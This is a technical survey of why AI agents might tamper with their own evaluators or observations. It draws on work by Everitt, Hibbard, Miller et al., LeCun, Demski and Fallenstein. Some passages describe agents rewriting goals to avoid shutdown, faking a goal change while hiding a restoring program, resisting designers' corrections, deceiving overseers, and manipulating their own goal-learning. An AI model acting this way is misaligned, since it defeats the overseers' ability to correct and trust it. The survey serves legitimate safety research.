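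0.6 + 0.9 × [7·(1 − q) + 1·q] = 6.9 − 5.4q.

This exceeds 6 whenever q is below 1/6. If q is 0.1, trying the command is a sound decision given what the agent knows, so the agent tries it and has a 10% chance of losing its evaluator.

This kind of mistake is hard to correct. After most failed experiments an agent can learn what went wrong and do better, but a chess agent with a constant evaluator has no reason to play well or to restore the old evaluator. The agent would therefore gain by testing the command first. If it could do so on a copy of itself without reducing its total, it would install only the faster search, and its expected total would rise from 6.36 to 6.81. Hibbard similarly suggests that an agent's model of its environment should include its own implementation, so that it can evaluate changes to that implementation.

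Random exploration bypasses any such check, because the agent does not score its random moves before making them, so its utility function cannot rule any of them out. Suppose the chess agent submits a random string on 1% of its moves, choosing from 50 strings, one of which replaces its evaluator. The chance that it submits that string is 1 in 5,000 on each move, but about 86% over 10,000 moves. Theorem 16 does not cover such an agent, because it assumes an initial policy that is optimal by the agent's own beliefs, and random moves usually are not.

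### When observations depend on the evaluator

An agent can learn about a modification only if it notices some effect, and the 2016 model leaves it little to notice. Everitt and colleagues use the name "modification independence" for their assumption that modifications affect observations only through the agent's later actions. Stated exactly, deleting every self-modification from the record of the past would not change the probabilities of the next observation:

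ρ(e | history with its modifications) = ρ(e | the same history without them).

Here e is the next observation and ρ is the agent's belief. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly a technical assumption and consider it reasonable if the agent's internals have "some integrity".

A real robot might run its evaluator and its camera software on the same processor. An edit to the evaluator could then corrupt the camera's images, or it could free memory and make them sharper. Imagine a chess robot that watches a physical board and sometimes mistakes a bishop for a pawn. A cruder evaluator would cost it 0.02 a step, but the sharper images would gain it 0.05. Its later play would score 0.63 a step, so the plan would be worth

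0.6 + 0.9 × 6.3 = 6.27.

This is more than 6, so the robot would change its evaluator even though it judges the future entirely by its present utility function.

The proof of Theorem 16 fails here. It concludes that making a move and keeping the original policy is worth more than making the same move and installing a flawed one. That follows only if both choices lead to the same observations with the same probabilities, and they don't, because a robot that keeps its original evaluator also keeps getting blurred images. The planner still takes whichever plan is best by its present utility function, but that plan may include a different evaluator.

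The assumption also fails when others can read the agent's code. Orseau and Ring's environment, which gives one particular program no reward, is an extreme case. Other agents might treat a planner better or worse depending on the goal they find in its code, which gives the planner a reason to change that goal.

### Being paid to adopt another goal

Suppose a planner expects to achieve 300 units of its present utility. Another party offers to supply 100 more units if the planner adopts a different goal. The changed planner would still do some things that serve the old goal, but 60 units' worth fewer. By its present utility function, its options are worth:

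- Keep the goal: 300
- Change the goal: 300 − 60 + 100 = 340

The planner should accept as long as the probability that the other party will pay is above 60%.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, study such bargains, which Omohundro had described briefly. They argue that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to leave it better off, as judged by its current utility function. They expect this mainly when the agent cares how others will treat it and those others can at least partly observe its utility function.

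Their main example is an AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers are likely to turn it off. It could promise to look after the programmers, but they would expect it to break the promise once it was safe from shutdown. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. It calculates that it will make more paperclips this way, because the programmers will leave it running.

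This is not self-deception, because the planner needs no false belief and the 100 units are real gains by its current standard. The scores that the new evaluator will produce do not enter the calculation. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies gives itself an intense dislike of green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips of any colour. The change is therefore worth making, even though the new evaluator will give the result a terrible score.

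Miller and colleagues treat wireheading as a different case. They imagine an agent that seems to pursue some goal but discovers it can directly raise the number in its "utilometer", the internal memory that measures its progress. They conclude that the agent's goal was always to maximise that number, and that people were wrong about it. That makes the agent like Demski's planner A, which picks the action that maximises whatever its module will output.

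A series of bargains can ruin an agent's original goal, even if each one looks worthwhile under the goal the agent has at the time. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each giving half its weight to the other's goal. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips.

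To prevent this, the paperclip maximiser could have written a condition into its new utility function that rules out any further change its original function would score as a loss. A planner with enough foresight might also refuse the first bargain. In the numerical example, if the changed planner has a probability r of later bargaining away everything it now values, accepting is worth only 340 × (1 − r), which falls below 300 once r exceeds about 12%. The disaster therefore depends on the planner failing to foresee the later bargain or underestimating its likelihood.

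The planner would do better still by taking the payment and only pretending to change, which would be worth 400. If the only penalty for discovery is losing the payment, pretending is better than a real change when the probability of discovery is below 60%. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to fake. A planner might also make a real change but hide a program near its code to restore the old goal later. The changed planner would not want its old goal back, so it would have a reason to search itself for such programs.

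How much of its goal an agent would give up depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far more powerful than everyone else to keep its utility function, because it need not care how others treat it. They also consider many AIs with the same technology competing for scarce resources, where a slight disadvantage is fatal. They argue that the survivors would give almost all their weight to influencing one another, because any AI that held back would die. This conclusion assumes that the AIs fail to agree on limits, and it rests on simple games and an analogy with perfectly competitive markets, not on a general proof. The worked example needs only one credible offer from one other party.

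### Changes made by others

These results about motive do not rule out tampering by outsiders. Hibbard's proof assumes that the environment cannot write to the agent's program, and Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that someone else, such as the agent's creator, might change its utility function. Hibbard acknowledges that a real agent needs a physical implementation and that, because our knowledge of physics is not settled, "there is no provable constraint on its future behavior". He adds that an agent might make a mistake or be unable to stop other agents from corrupting its implementation.

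A planner that judges futures by its present goal has a reason to guard against this. Suppose that after each step there is a 1% chance that an intruder replaces the chess agent's evaluator with one that always returns 1. If V is the agent's expected total while its evaluator is intact, then

V = 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.99·V + 0.01 × 1),

which gives a V of about 5.59. Without the threat it would be 6. The agent would therefore be willing to give up about 0.04 a step, or 7% of its score, for complete protection. The calculation is the same whether the intruder is a vandal or a designer trying to correct a mistake, if both would reduce the agent's later play by the same amount.

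### Hiding the goal from the agent

Designers can also try to keep the agent away from its evaluator, whatever its motives. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes an "oblivious agent" that does not know what goal it is pursuing. It can submit an imagined state of the world to a black box and receive a score, but it cannot examine or modify the function inside, and its model of itself does not include that function. Once it has chosen a state to aim for, it forgets the score. It also cannot delete anything else from its memory. Its full utility is

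u = u′(s) − k,

where u′(s) is the hidden function's score for the state s, and k is a penalty for knowing about the hidden function.

Garcia argues that this agent will try to do what its designers want, whatever function is in the box. If it misbehaves, they will correct it, and it can never forget what it learns about its goal from the correction. It therefore has a reason to work out what they want and avoid being corrected. For example, suppose cheating scores 100 and an approved plan scores 60. If the designers are certain to notice the cheating, any penalty above 40 makes the approved plan better.

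Cheating in secret is harder to deter. Garcia points out that a large enough penalty will always deter the agent unless it is certain of getting away with it. But the penalty must be larger the better the agent is at deception. In the same example, it must exceed 400 if the chance of discovery is 10%, and 4,000 if it is 1%. The designers would have to set the penalty without knowing how skilled the agent will become. Garcia also concedes that the agent might try to change what the designers want. He has not tested the design, and thought in 2024 that no existing agent understood other minds well enough for a test.

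The black box is meant to make the agent unable to tamper, but Garcia assumes that designers can build it and does not show how. If the box is a chip inside a robot, the robot may still be able to reach it with its hands even if its software cannot read it. The penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid corrections, so it deters tampering only if the designers are likely to notice.

Hiding the goal may also weaken the protection that comes from foresight. An agent whose self-model leaves out the evaluator may be unable to predict how it would behave with a different evaluator. Like the ignorant agent, it might then damage its evaluator by accident.

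### Fixing the cost module in place

Yann LeCun's proposal aims to fix the goal in place instead of concealing it. He published the design in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Its cost module has a hard-wired core, the "intrinsic cost", and, according to Meta AI, a trainable critic that predicts the intrinsic cost of future situations. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, quotes the relevant passages in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). LeCun says that neither learning nor "external modifications" must be able to change the intrinsic cost, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. However, he also lets another part of the agent, the configurator, modulate the intrinsic cost at different times, so the score could change even if the circuit stayed the same.

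LeCun (2024) described a later version in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, in which the planner looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. A task cost measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and guardrail costs are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". If a quick route has a task cost of 2 but a guardrail cost of 50, the planner will choose a slow route with a task cost of 5 and no guardrail cost. The guardrails apply to every predicted step, and to every level when planners are stacked. LeCun recommends this kind of planning over reinforcement learning, which he would use only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan does not turn out as predicted.

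LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now pursues this approach at his own company, AMI Labs. It raised $1.03 billion to build systems that predict what will happen next and choose actions accordingly, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) still describes planning as specifying a target state and using optimisation to find the interventions that lead to it. At an event reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". The rover and the undocumented command show that this also applies to an agent's effects on itself.

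Whether the fixed module removes the motive to tamper depends on how the planner uses it. In the passages Byrnes quotes, the module takes as input either the current state of the world or future states predicted by the world model. A planner that runs its current module on each predicted state is like Demski's planner B and has no motive to rewire the module, even if it could.

The critic could restore the planner's motive to tamper. LeCun's design stores past states together with their costs. Suppose the critic learns from this record, and a loose wire once made the cost module output very low costs. The critic might then learn to predict low costs whenever the wire is loose, and a planner that relied on the critic would have a reason to loosen it. An immutable cost module would never produce such misleading records, but it would prevent tampering by removing the means rather than the motive.

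In a Fortune interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called a series of incidents with rogue AI agents "totally preventable" and blamed poorly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. In one incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun may be right that better sandboxes would have held, but the incidents show that agents can get through barriers their developers relied on. The barrier protecting a fixed evaluator would have to hold against the agent that the evaluator is part of.

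Byrnes mainly criticises LeCun's account of what the module should contain. LeCun suggests drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, and Byrnes argues that each would give an AI a reason to escape human control. An AI built to avoid a low battery might try to secure its own power supply in case people do not recharge it. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would reliably make an AI care about people. If designers instead trained a network to recognise human joy and froze it inside the module, the AI might look for inputs that fool the network, such as films with strange textures. Making the module immutable would not prevent this, because the AI could fool the network without altering it.

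A more specific problem with immutability came up in the comments on Byrnes's essay. A reader pointed out that the module's input is the agent's internal description of the world, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this description keeps changing as the agent learns, and asked how a fixed module could go on interpreting it. Suppose the module adds a cost whenever the 17th number in the description is high, because that number tracks human pain. After further learning, the 17th number might track loud noises instead. The module, though unchanged, would now make the agent avoid noise and ignore pain. Another comment suggested making the higher levels of the world model learn so slowly that they barely change between versions of the AI. That would help the module's inputs keep their meaning, but would limit what the agent could learn while in use.

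## Whether a limited machine can apply its present goals consistently

The proofs that a planner will leave its evaluator alone assume that the planner can calculate its utility exactly and look as far ahead as it needs. In a complicated world, a real machine has to stop its predictions somewhere, estimate values it cannot compute, and approve changes to itself without working out all their consequences. Some of these limits only cause mistakes, but others give the machine a reason to change its evaluator even though it judges every future by its present goal.

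### Lookahead that moves with time

An agent can save computation by counting only the next N steps, much as many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead. The window moves with the agent, so an agent with a three-step window counts steps 1 to 3 at step 0 and steps 2 to 4 at step 1.

Suppose this planner can spend borrowed money. Spending yields 10 at step 1, when the planner must either stop or commit to two more rounds. Continuing yields 10 at each of steps 2 and 3, but costs 50 at step 4, when the debt falls due.

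At step 0 the planner prefers to continue spending, which it scores at 30 because the debt lies outside its window. But its successor (the same planner one step later) will count steps 2 to 4. The successor will score continuing at 10 + 10 − 50 = −30 and stopping at 0, so it will stop, and the first planner will get only 10. If the first planner edits its evaluator so that the successor counts two steps instead of three, the successor will score continuing at 20 and keep spending. The first planner will then get 30, so by its own count it gains 20 from the edit.

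In general, the present goal of an agent that counts N steps is best served if its successor counts N − 1, the next one N − 2, and so on, which turns the moving window into a fixed deadline. Changing the count this way is evaluator tampering, even though the planner uses its present goal throughout. Theorem 16 does not rule it out because it assumes a constant discount factor, which keeps the relative importance of future steps the same. With a moving window, "the next N steps" refers to different steps at different times, even if the evaluator's code stays the same.

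Economists and computer scientists call this time inconsistency. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove exactly which ways of weighting the future avoid it. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a later step t. The agent is time-consistent if and only if, for every k, there is a number α such that

d(k, t) = α·d(1, t) for all t from k onwards.

The relative weights of any two future steps must never change. A constant discount factor and a fixed deadline both meet this condition. The spending planner does not, because it first gives steps 3 and 4 weights of 1 and 0, then one step later gives both a weight of 1.

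In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a single reward that grows while it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that counts rewards only from the current step and the next waits at the first step because it plans to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it plans to collect 3/4 at the third, so it waits again, and it never collects anything. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 collects the 3/4 at the third step.

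The agent that waits forever has no motive to tamper, because it wrongly expects to follow its own plan. If it foresaw that its successor would wait too, it could shorten the successor's window to a single step, and the successor would take the 2/3 at once. Foresight would therefore give this agent a reason to tamper, whereas it kept the realistic agent in the chess example from tampering.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) draws the same distinction in a model of human choice. A "naive" walker heading for a vegetarian café takes a route past a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A "sophisticated" walker predicts this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) adds a "resolute" agent, which keeps the preferences it started with. A resolute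 planner would not need to edit its evaluator, but it would have to keep track of time. Under a constant discount factor, all three kinds of agent behave alike and are optimal.

A sophisticated agent that cannot edit its successor may give up some value to restrict it in other ways. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent whose best plan is worth 9 by its present weights. Its successor would depart from that plan, reducing the value to 5, so the agent chooses another option worth 8. Being able to rewrite its successor's weights would be worth 1 to this agent, the difference between 9 and 8.

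#### Steps the agent ignores and steps it cannot see

The spending planner has a motive only because its world model includes the debt at step 4 and its goal does not count it. If its world model stopped at step 3, it would see no reason for its successor to stop, so it would expect 30, get 10, and have no reason to edit anything beforehand. A short horizon therefore normally creates a motive only when it is in the goal and not in the world model. However, a planner that had learned from experience that its successors always stop at this point could have a motive to prevent that without having modelled the debt.

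*Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) points out that an agent considering what it will do tomorrow has to look as far ahead as tomorrow's horizon. It might as well use that horizon today, and repeating the argument pushes the horizon into the distant future. Extending the horizon makes sense for designers who care about the whole future and shortened it only to save computation, but a planner whose goal covers just three steps has no reason to do so.

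Designers can weaken the motive in several ways. A fixed deadline removes it, but they have to choose the date in advance, and the agent will ignore anything that happens afterward, such as a debt due the next day. A constant discount factor also removes it, at least for an agent that can add up utility over the whole future. Lattimore and Hutter show that cutting the sum off does little harm if the cut-off is far enough away. With a discount factor of 0.9 and at most 1 unit of utility per step, everything beyond the next 50 steps is worth at most about 0.05 out of a possible 10, so an agent that ignores those later steps has little to gain by binding its successors.

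A planner can also estimate what will happen after its planning window ends, as a Go program does when it rates the position at the end of its search. If the spending planner subtracted 50 for a debt still outstanding at step 3, it would score continuing at −20 and would prefer its successor to stop. Some motive may remain if later versions will make these estimates differently. Lattimore and Hutter think serious inconsistency is rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games have rewards like those in their example.

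The agent in Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* does not plan for successors. It evaluates only its possible next actions and assumes nothing about what form it will take later. It therefore never calculates that a successor with a shorter window would serve it better, but any concern for the long term has to come from the values it has learned to predict.

### Uncertainty about one's own utility function

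Demski's planner B scores each predicted history with the function now in its module, so it has to be able to run that function. In the same 2017 essay, Demski considers the case where the function is too hard to compute. The planner then has to estimate what the function would return, much as a person might guess the product of two long numbers without multiplying them. Human judgement could be this hard to compute even for a machine that knew every detail of a person's preferences.

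Uncertainty of this kind normally leads only to mistakes. But when the planner's choices are correlated with the answer to the calculation, the planner can treat its own decision as evidence about its utility function. This gives it a motive to prefer decisions that would make the function easy to satisfy.

In Demski's example, an AI wants whatever an imaginary human society, deliberating under ideal conditions, would decide is best. It cannot simulate that society, so it reasons about what the society would conclude. Suppose it infers that the society would contain an exact copy of itself. This could happen if the society's members realised they were part of a thought experiment and simulated the real world, including the AI, to understand what they were deciding about. Suppose also that the copy could break out of the simulation and take control of the deliberations. The copy does whatever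 the real AI does in the same situation, so if the real AI decides to seize control, it in effect determines what the society decides.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is 90% sure that the society, left alone, would ask for a difficult project, which the AI has a 30% chance of completing. There is a 10% chance that the society would instead ask for something trivial, which the AI is certain to achieve. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. Working on the difficult project is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and doing the trivial thing is worth 0.1. But a policy of taking over the deliberations and making the society ask for the trivial thing has an expected score of 1.

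In this case, the AI gains in the same way as an agent that rewrites its evaluator to accept an easier goal, even though its own evaluator is physically unchanged. The definition of its goal is also fixed, as in Orseau and Ring's proposal, and the AI never uses a future utility function in place of its present one.

We could try to stop the ideal society from ever building a copy of the AI, but Demski does not want safety to depend on what imaginary people do. He proposes that the AI ignore any influence its actions have on its estimate of its utility function, and act as if it could affect only the real world. In the numerical example, it would hold the 90% fixed while comparing its options. Taking over the society would then add nothing, so the AI would work on the difficult project, which is worth 0.27.

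This remedy resembles Stuart Armstrong's earlier work on making agents indifferent to changes in their goals. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) observes that learning values differs from learning facts because the agent's existing values may lead it to manipulate what it learns. He argues that the problem has a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to possible utility functions, though he thinks this design may be too restrictive. Demski's version must also separate finding out what the society would decide from influencing that decision, because an AI that ignored both would have no reason to think harder about its own goal.

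### Proving that a successor is safe

A planner may know its utility function perfectly and still be unable to tell whether a new version of itself would serve that function. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares examined an embedded agent that requires proof before it changes itself.

The agent has a default action and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It follows a suggestion only if the component supplies a valid proof that the suggestion's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Suppose the component suggests replacing the evaluator with one that computes the same function twice as fast, while leaving everything else unchanged, including the requirement for proofs.

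The agent may be unable to approve this rewrite, even though it looks obviously safe. It cannot check the successor's later actions one by one, because it does not yet know what they will be. It can prove that the successor will keep to its default unless the successor has a proof that departing from it is at least as good. But to conclude that the successor will act well, the agent also needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

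If both versions use the same axioms, that last step fails. Inconsistent axioms would let the successor prove anything, including that 0 = 1. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that its own axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent system of the relevant kind can do so. Löb's theorem, from 1955, adds that such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proofs only of statements it can already prove itself.

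Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. The agent's builders can justify its design because they believe that its axioms are sound, but the agent cannot use their argument to justify building another agent like itself. Fallenstein and Soares show that Gödel machines face the obstacle too. The obstacle does not lead the agent to tamper with its evaluator. The agent keeps the slow one it has and gets less done.

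#### Putting off a task for ever

The natural response is to loosen the rule by giving the agent an axiom that anything its successor proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares show how this can go wrong, using the example of an agent that wants somebody to press a certain button and does not care when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step.

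The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. It therefore concludes that it can wait. Every successor reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

The button agent's behaviour resembles that of Lattimore and Hutter's agent with the growing reward. But that agent changes its plan at each step because its window has moved, whereas the button agent has the same goal throughout and a false belief about what its successors will do.

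Discounting would block this informal argument, because with a discount factor of 0.9, pressing the button one step later is worth only 0.9 times as much as pressing it now. But discounting would not fix the logical problem, because a system that can prove its own consistency is inconsistent. An agent that relied on such a system could find a "proof" that any rewrite is safe, including one that makes its evaluator return 1 for every history. The agent would have no motive to install that evaluator, but it could no longer rely on proofs to reject a bad suggestion.

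#### Attempts to get round the obstacle

One partial solution gives each successor weaker axioms. An agent using a system called T₇ can prove that T₆ is trustworthy, T₆ can prove the same of T₅, and so on. The agent can approve seven rewrites before it reaches T₀ and can approve no more. Fallenstein and Soares find it more promising to use an endless sequence of systems in which each can prove that the next is trustworthy on a restricted class of statements. This class includes "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", for every t, if a computer can check each case. With suitable discounting, an agent can use this sequence to justify rewrites indefinitely.

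*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules that govern belief. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle.

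Replacing formal proof with another automatic test does not entirely remove the difficulty. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no program that always finishes can accept every improvement to an agent and reject everything else. For any such test, they construct an update that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Adding randomness does not help. A test that requires proofs can avoid every bad update, but it will miss infinitely many good ones.

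A test with a time limit can measure exactly how well an agent performs within that limit, yet repeated updates that raise its score can make the agent worse overall. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but too slowly to pass any of them on the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough to pass one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five tasks. This can happen even if no version of the agent has a motive to fool the test. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally running a longer test, which would expose the loss.

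### Trusting a successor without proof

An agent that reasons with probabilities may not need proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They look for conditions under which such an agent would not want to modify its later self. An earlier probabilistic system, designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle, turned out to suffer from the procrastination paradox.

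Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. They illustrate it with a perfect predictor that tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that pays on heads therefore gains (100 − 10)/2 = $45 on average. An ordinary agent refuses once it has seen heads, because paying is then a pure loss. Before the toss, it would gain $45 on average by rewriting itself to pay, whereas the updateless agent pays without a rewrite.

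Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that the world responds only to what the agent does, not to how it thinks, which excludes the bargains that Miller and colleagues describe. In the most realistic version of the theorem, each modification can change only one of the agent's responses. The agent need not know which action it will choose later, but it must estimate that action's value at least as highly as it would if it knew. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and consider the assumption rather strong.

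The theorem also does not cover the AI in the ideal-society example. An updateless agent scores an action by the utility it expects given that it takes that action. If the agent is uncertain about its utility function, and that function is correlated with its choices, the correlation affects the score. The agent might then favour actions that imply an easier goal, even if it leaves its own code alone. Demski's 2017 remedy would have to ignore the correlation with the utility function but still count the correlation with the predictor with the coin, and the theorem includes no such exception.

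Demski and colleagues leave the case of limited computing power open. An agent that has not had time to think may start with almost arbitrary beliefs, and commitments based on those beliefs could be bad. Demski is still working on the question. A project described on MATS's *Abram Demski* page models human progress and AI progress as two reasoners with limited computing power, to study when one should trust the other.

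### Small errors that grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines how much harm self-modification can do to a slightly imperfect agent. It starts from the model that Everitt and colleagues used for the chess agent, and recovers Theorem 16 as the special case with no errors.

The dangerous imperfection is in optimisation. Suppose that an agent may choose any plan whose value is within ε of the best. A loss of size L that begins at step t counts, at step 1, for only γᵗ⁻¹·L. The agent may therefore accept a modification that will eventually cost it as much as

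L = ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the maximum possible loss of 1/(1 − γ). With a γ of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, the possible loss grows tenfold about every 22 steps. After 66 steps it has reached about 10, which is everything the agent could have achieved from then on.

For example, the agent might install a program that works normally for 66 steps and then replaces the evaluator with one that always returns 1. At step 1, even a total loss after that point counts for less than 0.01, which is within the agent's tolerance, so the agent may accept the plan even though it gains nothing from the replacement. An agent with the same tolerance that cannot modify itself has to choose again at every step, so its expected loss from any step onwards stays within 0.01.

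Errors in what the agent knows do not compound in this way. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that optimises perfectly but whose utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it has been running. It will not install a successor that is worse according to its own slightly mistaken utility function. The same holds for a slightly inaccurate world model, and for a discount factor that is wrong but constant. A constant factor, unlike a moving window, gives successive versions of the agent the same priorities.

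These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that real agents would deteriorate this fast. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent. An agent that knew about its own errors might be more reluctant to modify itself, but its reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors, so they leave the question open.

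## Whether the argument covers faked evidence and goals still being learned

Judging futures by present goals can keep a planner from rewriting its evaluator, but it does not protect the information the evaluator receives. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to their 2016 paper. Theorem 16 shows that the chess agent will not change its utility function for the worse, but it does not rule out tampering with the program that reports the board.

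In the worked example, the agent expects 0.6 a step from honest play, for a total of 6. Suppose it can make a good move and, in the same step, alter the chess program so that every later report shows a win and a reward of 1. Its original utility function returns the latest reward, so this plan is worth

0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6.

The agent therefore alters the program. It has foreseen the consequences and judged them by its current goal, and its evaluator still computes the original function.

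The argument has a similar gap when an agent has to learn its goal. What people tell it about the goal is also an input, and the agent may be able to influence what they say.

### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard's remedy for faked observations is to have the agent infer a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, then compute utility from the state of that model. He compares this to caring about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he evaluates that belief rather than anything he can see. Watching a film changes his observations but not his beliefs about the dogs.

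Hibbard's 2012 paper tests the idea on two very small worlds. The second contains a variable s that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. At each step the agent guesses the next value of s and scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It normally observes s directly, but it can switch on a delusion box and choose what it observes.

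The agent spends a training period learning how this world works. If it overrides its observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the agent's model comes to include s as a separate variable. After training, the agent switches to its permanent utility function, which compares its guess with the value of s in the model.

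An agent that observes accurately can predict s on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, when the value is random. Its average score is

(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875.

An agent that keeps the delusion box on cannot follow s, so it guesses right half the time and averages 0.5. It therefore leaves the box off. If the utility function had compared the guess with the observation instead, the agent could have shown itself whatever it had guessed and scored 1 at every step.

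The example rules out constant but not occasional self-deception. An agent that looks at s once after each random change knows the value of s for the rest of the four steps, so it could fake the other observations and still average 0.875. It values accurate observation only when it needs the information.

Hibbard's first example shows the same dependence. The agent has to guess a variable it never observes directly but can work out from two others. The variables normally run through a repeating cycle of seven steps, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. Hibbard proves that the agent will not use the delusion box, because the agent would then lose track of these disruptions. After 50 steps without real observations, the chance that nothing has disrupted the cycle falls to about 61%.

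If disruptions never happened, an agent that had learned the cycle could predict the hidden variable forever without observing it again. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer values further observation. It still gains nothing by deceiving itself, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so.

#### What the remedy requires

Hibbard says that the paper offers two examples, not a proof covering a broad class of agents. The approach also needs some prior knowledge of the world. Designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what the function should refer to. If they want John Smith to be healthy, they might supply his name, address and photograph, and the agent must then find something in its model that fits. The agent fails or keeps searching if it finds no match, and will look after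 the wrong thing if that fits the description.

The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply for gross errors, but an otherwise accurate model could contain one mistake that makes a worthless plan look excellent.

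In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's idea under the name "belief-based rewards". The agent's world model summarises its history as a list of numbers called the belief state, which the reward function scores. They find that this design removes the motive to tamper with observations only if the function interprets the belief state correctly. Otherwise, the agent may gain by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether it has done its task, since a belief state cannot contain information that was never in the history.

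Learning can also cause a problem, because an unchanged reward function may evaluate the belief state incorrectly once the world model encodes the same beliefs differently, as with LeCun's fixed cost module. An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its old world model, and so learn less. Designers can avoid this by updating the reward function whenever the model changes, or by building the agent to plan as if its present model would stay in use. An agent that plans this way has no reason to influence its future model, but it also will not prepare for the change.

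### Goals learned from evidence

Hibbard's agent knows what it wants and has to find it in the world. In his 2011 paper, Dewey proposed an agent that is unsure what it wants. It has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that gives each one a probability, depending on the history. It scores a possible future h as

u′(h) = Σ P(U | h)·U(h), summed over every utility function U in the pool.

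P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right function, given everything that has happened by the end of h. The agent therefore judges a possible future by what it would have learned about its goal by the end of it, not by what it believes now.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows why this matters with an example from a comedy sketch. An agent thinks it equally likely that its purpose is to bake cakes or to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whatever it is told.

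Suppose the agent uses its present, evenly divided values to score the results of asking. Half the time it will bake a cake, worth 0.5 × 1, and half the time it will cause three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so it does not ask. If it instead uses the values it will have after the answer, it will know that what it does is right, so the cake is worth the full 1 and the three deaths the full 3. The average is 2, so it asks.

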